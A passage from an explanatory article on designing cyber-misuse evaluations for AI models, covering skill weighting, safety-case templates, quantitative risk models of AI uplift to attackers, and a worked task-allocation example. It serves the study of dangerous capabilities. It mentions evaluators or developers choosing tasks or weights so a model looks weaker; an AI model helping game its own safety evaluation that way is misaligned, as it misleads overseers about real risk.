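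Rodriguez and colleagues then took 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Pattern Labs, each testing one or more of the bottleneck skills. Pattern Labs had kept the challenges private, so models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. In the framework's final stage, evaluators combine the results into a score for how far a model cuts attackers' costs. The paper reports success rates instead. It also mentions weighting individual techniques by how common they are, but doesn't give the weights.

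### One set of results, several scores

The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 challenges (22%), and its success rate varied widely between skills. The model is far too old to indicate what models can do now, but its results still show how much the mix of areas matters.

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and identification) | 40% |
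| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% |

With equal weights, the model's answers get an overall score of 21.8%. The same answers score 12.5% if exploitation gets 70% of the weight and the other skills get 10% each, and 32.7% if operational security gets the 70% instead.

Rodriguez and colleagues observe that evaluators pay much attention to exploitation and often overlook evasion and persistence. A developer who did the same would have reported a score close to the lowest of these.

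A second problem is the small number of tasks in each area. If each challenge tested only one skill, the published figures fit only one division of the 50: 15 challenges on operational security, 10 on malware, 9 on reconnaissance and 16 on exploitation. The model would then have solved one of the nine reconnaissance challenges, and its true success rate could be anything from below 1% to 48%. Finding out whether the model was bad at the second most expensive stage or just unlucky would require more reconnaissance tasks, because changing the weights doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

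### Deriving tasks from a risk model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. Their argument moves from an attacker to a test in five steps:

1. Describe a risk model, which consists of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In their example, a technical person without security expertise finds and exploits flaws in critical infrastructure.
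2. Choose proxy tasks, which are testable tasks whose results should predict success in the real attack. The example uses one set of challenges on finding vulnerabilities and another on exploiting them.
3. Set a threshold by finding out how well the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice", does on those tasks unaided.
4. Decide how to run the tests: with the model working alone, with a person overseeing it, or with a person using it as an assistant.
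5. Test the model, and show that the evaluators tried hard enough to bring out its abilities.

The template helps in choosing areas mainly because it requires a supporting claim at every step, such as that the list of risk models is adequate or that the proxy tasks predict performance on the real tasks. A developer who leaves out fraud has to state that the remaining risk models are sufficient, and a reviewer can ask for the evidence.

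Goemans and colleagues advise starting with the attacks that need the least sophisticated skills, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This shortcut could save a lot of work, but it assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed four of the eight challenges that experts had labelled easy and solved one of the 12 labelled hard. One solved challenge is weak evidence, but it's enough to make the shortcut doubtful for models with uneven skills.

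The template lists other ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on, which is a reason to have outsiders review the selection. A complete safety case also has to show that individually acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable total. It could fail to show this for ordinary fraud, because no single scam is a catastrophe but the combined harm could be unacceptable.

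Designers also need a way to turn an attack into specific tasks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* starts with real incidents. Analysts extract the attacker's decisions and constraints and arrange them as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal. They mark each point in the tree with the skills it requires, then build an environment that no model has seen. A designer could treat a criminal tutorial in the same way, by matching each step to a CyBOK heading and writing tasks for the steps where readers report getting stuck. CyBOK would then show which related subjects the tutorial omits.

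The argument that a model is safe because it can't carry out an attack works only while the model fails the tests. That argument no longer holds for some kinds of intrusion by the models that got through AISI's simulated networks in 2026. Evaluators can't tell from a pass alone whether intrusion deserves more tasks than fraud, so they also need some estimate of the harm each could cause.

### Estimating added harm

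Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reliably evaluate numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI. In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues published numerical models anyway, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They wanted to help experts pinpoint disagreements, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

Murray and colleagues built their scenarios by combining attackers, targets and methods of attack. They started with Google DeepMind's seven types as the methods, but reworked the list with security experts because they found it didn't describe whole attacks. Phishing, for example, is only one step. They then favoured combinations that had been common in the past and removed those that were unrealistic, near-duplicates or unlikely to benefit from AI. The nine remaining scenarios range from phishing by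 amateurs, through ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure, to espionage by the most capable states.

For each scenario,

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself the product of one probability for each ATT&CK tactic the attack requires. Murray and colleagues estimated every factor for a world without useful AI, then again for attackers with unrestricted access to a model of a given ability. They defined ability by the hardest task a model could solve on one of two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking-competition tasks) or BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities).

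The second set of estimates relied on judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. They considered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, even this required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and a rationale.

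For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated five different experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which had both human and simulated estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies the factors, these gaps compound, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

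In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 increased the expected loss, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. No single factor in the formula explained the increases across scenarios. The paper's summary lists Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the ATT&CK tactics that gained most from AI, and its detailed results also include Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation.

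Expected losses fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the averages, so part of the fall comes from how the language model expresses uncertainty. An evaluator shouldn't drop espionage tasks because of this fall.

The phishing result also calls for caution, because neither benchmark tests social engineering and the estimate relies on scores for other skills. Phishing tasks are worth writing because they would replace this guess with a direct measurement in the scenario with the largest estimated increase. The nine scenarios are less helpful for card fraud or romance scams, since they all target organisations or infrastructure.

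*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), recommends Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use. A Bayesian network links variables, such as how convincing a model's phishing messages are and how many messages attackers send, and recalculates all their probabilities when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues present the method and illustrate it, mainly with phishing, but don't provide new risk figures.

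One way to combine expert opinion with test results is to count the opinion as a chosen number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of AI-written messages would succeed, and the evaluator counts this as two successes in ten attempts. If an experiment then records 45 successes in 90 attempts, the updated estimate is (2 + 45)/(10 + 90), or 47%. The opinion supplies the initial estimate but has less influence as results accumulate. An evaluator can also change one variable at a time to see which affects the final risk most, and test that one next.

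The evidence that goes into such a network still needs a suitable baseline. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised phishing emails, compared with 12% for traditional phishing emails and about 54% for messages by human experts. The uplift is therefore about 42 percentage points for someone who would otherwise send traditional phishing emails. An expert would save time but gain roughly no uplift per message. Jackson and colleagues also report that phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025. This is weaker evidence because the period began more than two years before ChatGPT was released and the count doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

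### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. An evaluator has four attack areas and enough money for 100 tasks. For each area, the evaluator estimates the number of attempts a year, the uplift (*p*₁ − *p*₀) and the severity, and calculates

added harm = attempts × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × severity.

| Attack area | Attempts a year | Uplift | Severity | Added harm a year | Share of attempts | Share of added harm |
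|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,000 | 0.03 | $5,000 | $0.15 million | 67% | 1% |
| Phishing against companies | 400 | 0.05 | $50,000 | $1 million | 27% | 6% |
| Attacks on unpatched software | 100 | 0.10 | $500,000 | $5 million | 7% | 31% |
| Attacks on industrial control systems | 2 | 0.05 | $100 million | $10 million | 0.1% | 62% |

Fraud accounts for two-thirds of the attempts but 1% of the added harm. An evaluator who allocated 100 tasks in proportion to attempts would write 67 on fraud and none on industrial control.

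Dividing the 100 tasks strictly by added harm would leave only one for fraud, too few to reveal whether the estimate for fraud was badly wrong. So the evaluator first gives each area 10 tasks, then divides the remaining 60 in proportion to added harm. After rounding, fraud gets 10 tasks, phishing 14, unpatched software 29 and industrial control 47.

Ten tasks are enough to raise concern about a model but too few to give much reassurance. If a model fails all ten, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate for tasks of that kind is still 26%.

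The split is very sensitive to the guess about uplift for industrial control. If that uplift is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the added harm from industrial control falls from $10 million to $2 million, and its share from 62% to 25%. Unpatched software becomes the largest area, and the same rule gives 11 tasks to fraud, 17 to phishing, 47 to unpatched software and 25 to industrial control.

Crime records couldn't settle which guess is right. With two attempts a year, an uplift of 0.05 means one extra successful attack every 10 years, and an uplift of 0.01 means one every 50 years. The evaluator would have to rely on tests and expert judgement, and should publish how the tasks are split under each assumption. The disagreement matters less if an area gets plenty of tasks either way.

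The formula also assumes that AI leaves the number of attempts unchanged, which is least plausible for fraud. If the chance of success rises from 2% to 5% (the uplift of 0.03) and attempts rise from 1,000 to 3,000, losses grow from $100,000 (1,000 × 0.02 × $5,000) to $750,000 (3,000 × 0.05 × $5,000). The added harm is $650,000, more than four times the figure in the table. That is still a small part of the total here, but fraud could overtake phishing if attempts rose further or each victim lost more.

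Finally, the result depends on the baseline. Jackson and colleagues object that comparing each release only with existing models can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If each of five releases adds 4 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, each increase looks small, but together they add 20 points. Evaluators can avoid hiding this accumulated change by calculating the added harm against two baselines, existing AI and no AI.

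### Why task numbers and weights are separate choices

As in the driving test, an area's weight is separate from its number of tasks, which affects only how precisely the evaluator measures that area. The worked example divided the tasks among areas according to expected added harm, but those shares would be the wrong weights for the final result because they already include a guess about uplift. The evaluation is supposed to replace that guess with a measurement, and weighting the measured results by the same shares would count uplift twice.

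For a total in dollars, each area's weight should be its attempts multiplied by its severity. In the example, each percentage point of measured uplift adds $50,000 a year to the total in fraud, $200,000 in phishing, $500,000 in unpatched software and $2 million in industrial control. A one-point error in industrial control therefore changes the total 40 times as much as a one-point error in fraud, which is a good reason to measure uplift in industrial control more precisely.

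Practical limits can change the number of tasks in an area without changing its weight. AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to build, and few evaluators could afford 47 industrial systems of that quality. With 12 tasks instead of 47, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% would grow from about 14 to 28 percentage points. The area's weight should stay the same, because an attack on a power grid is no less harmful for being expensive to simulate. Similarly, a developer might easily generate 500 phishing tasks, which would make the phishing result more precise but should not make phishing count for more in the total.

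Evaluators should fix the weights before they see any results. Otherwise, a developer could choose which result to report, such as 12.5% or 32.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Publishing the result for each area would let readers who disagree with the weights apply their own.

### How an average can hide a decisive skill

Weights adjust how much each area counts, but not how much each task counts within an area. Irregular notes that an area such as vulnerability discovery covers very different tasks. An average score across those tasks can hide how well a model performs on the one skill that decides the outcome.

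Suppose an attack has four necessary steps, and two models each average 75% task completion across the steps. The first completes 75% of the tasks at every step, so if the steps are independent, its chance of carrying out the whole attack is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The second completes every task at three of the steps and none at the fourth, so it never finishes the attack alone but always does with a person who can do the fourth step. Which model is more dangerous therefore depends on who is using it, even though their averages are the same.

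A low average can be just as misleading. If five of the 47 industrial-control tasks test the step that stops most attackers, a model that solves only those five scores 11%, even though it can get attackers past that step.

Evaluators can report each skill separately and name the decisive ones in advance. If a model passes the tasks for a decisive skill, evaluators should examine it more closely, whatever its average score. This requires some tasks that each test a single skill. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* observes that popular evaluations typically use capture-the-flag challenges that require several skills at once, and a failure on such a challenge doesn't show which skill the model lacked. Evaluators also need complete attack chains to test whether a model can combine the steps.

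### When to redraw the sample

Removing one bottleneck can create others. If AI eliminated the cost of weaponization in the 13 attacks whose costs Google's experts estimated, the average cost of an attack would fall by roughly 36%. Reconnaissance's share of the average cost would then rise from 19% to about 30%, while exploitation and delivery would rise from under 10% each to about 15% and 13%. Evaluators who kept testing weaponization would be measuring a stage that no longer held attackers back.

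Offenders also change their methods for reasons unrelated to AI. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group known for stealing and encrypting victims' data, which now increasingly just steals it. Encryption tasks would be less relevant to that group than they used to be. Murray and colleagues add that data more than a year old may not reflect current crime, although evaluators often have nothing newer.

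Several events should therefore prompt a review of the areas and weights:

- A model solves nearly every task in an area, as happened with AISI's longest tasks in 2026.
- A model gains a new way of acting, such as running commands or speaking to a victim by phone. Mai and colleagues, whose fraud test covered only text, recommend extending such tests to other media.
- Investigators document an attack that fits none of the existing areas.
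- New evidence changes an estimate enough to reorder the areas, as the lower uplift for industrial control did in the example.

In the safety case Goemans and colleagues propose, the developer monitors both the use of its model and the wider threat, and commits beforehand to a procedure for revising the argument if a new kind of attack appears. They acknowledge that harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, especially with open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Evaluators of those models have more reason to include areas where offenders haven't used AI yet.

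A new sample makes it harder to compare models over time. If only the area weights have changed, evaluators can recalculate old scores from the results for each area. If the tasks have changed, they need to run at least one model on both the old and new sets. Suppose that model scores 60% on the old set and 40% on the new one. A later model that scores 45% on the new set would be a small improvement, but anyone comparing that score with the old 60% would think models had become less capable.
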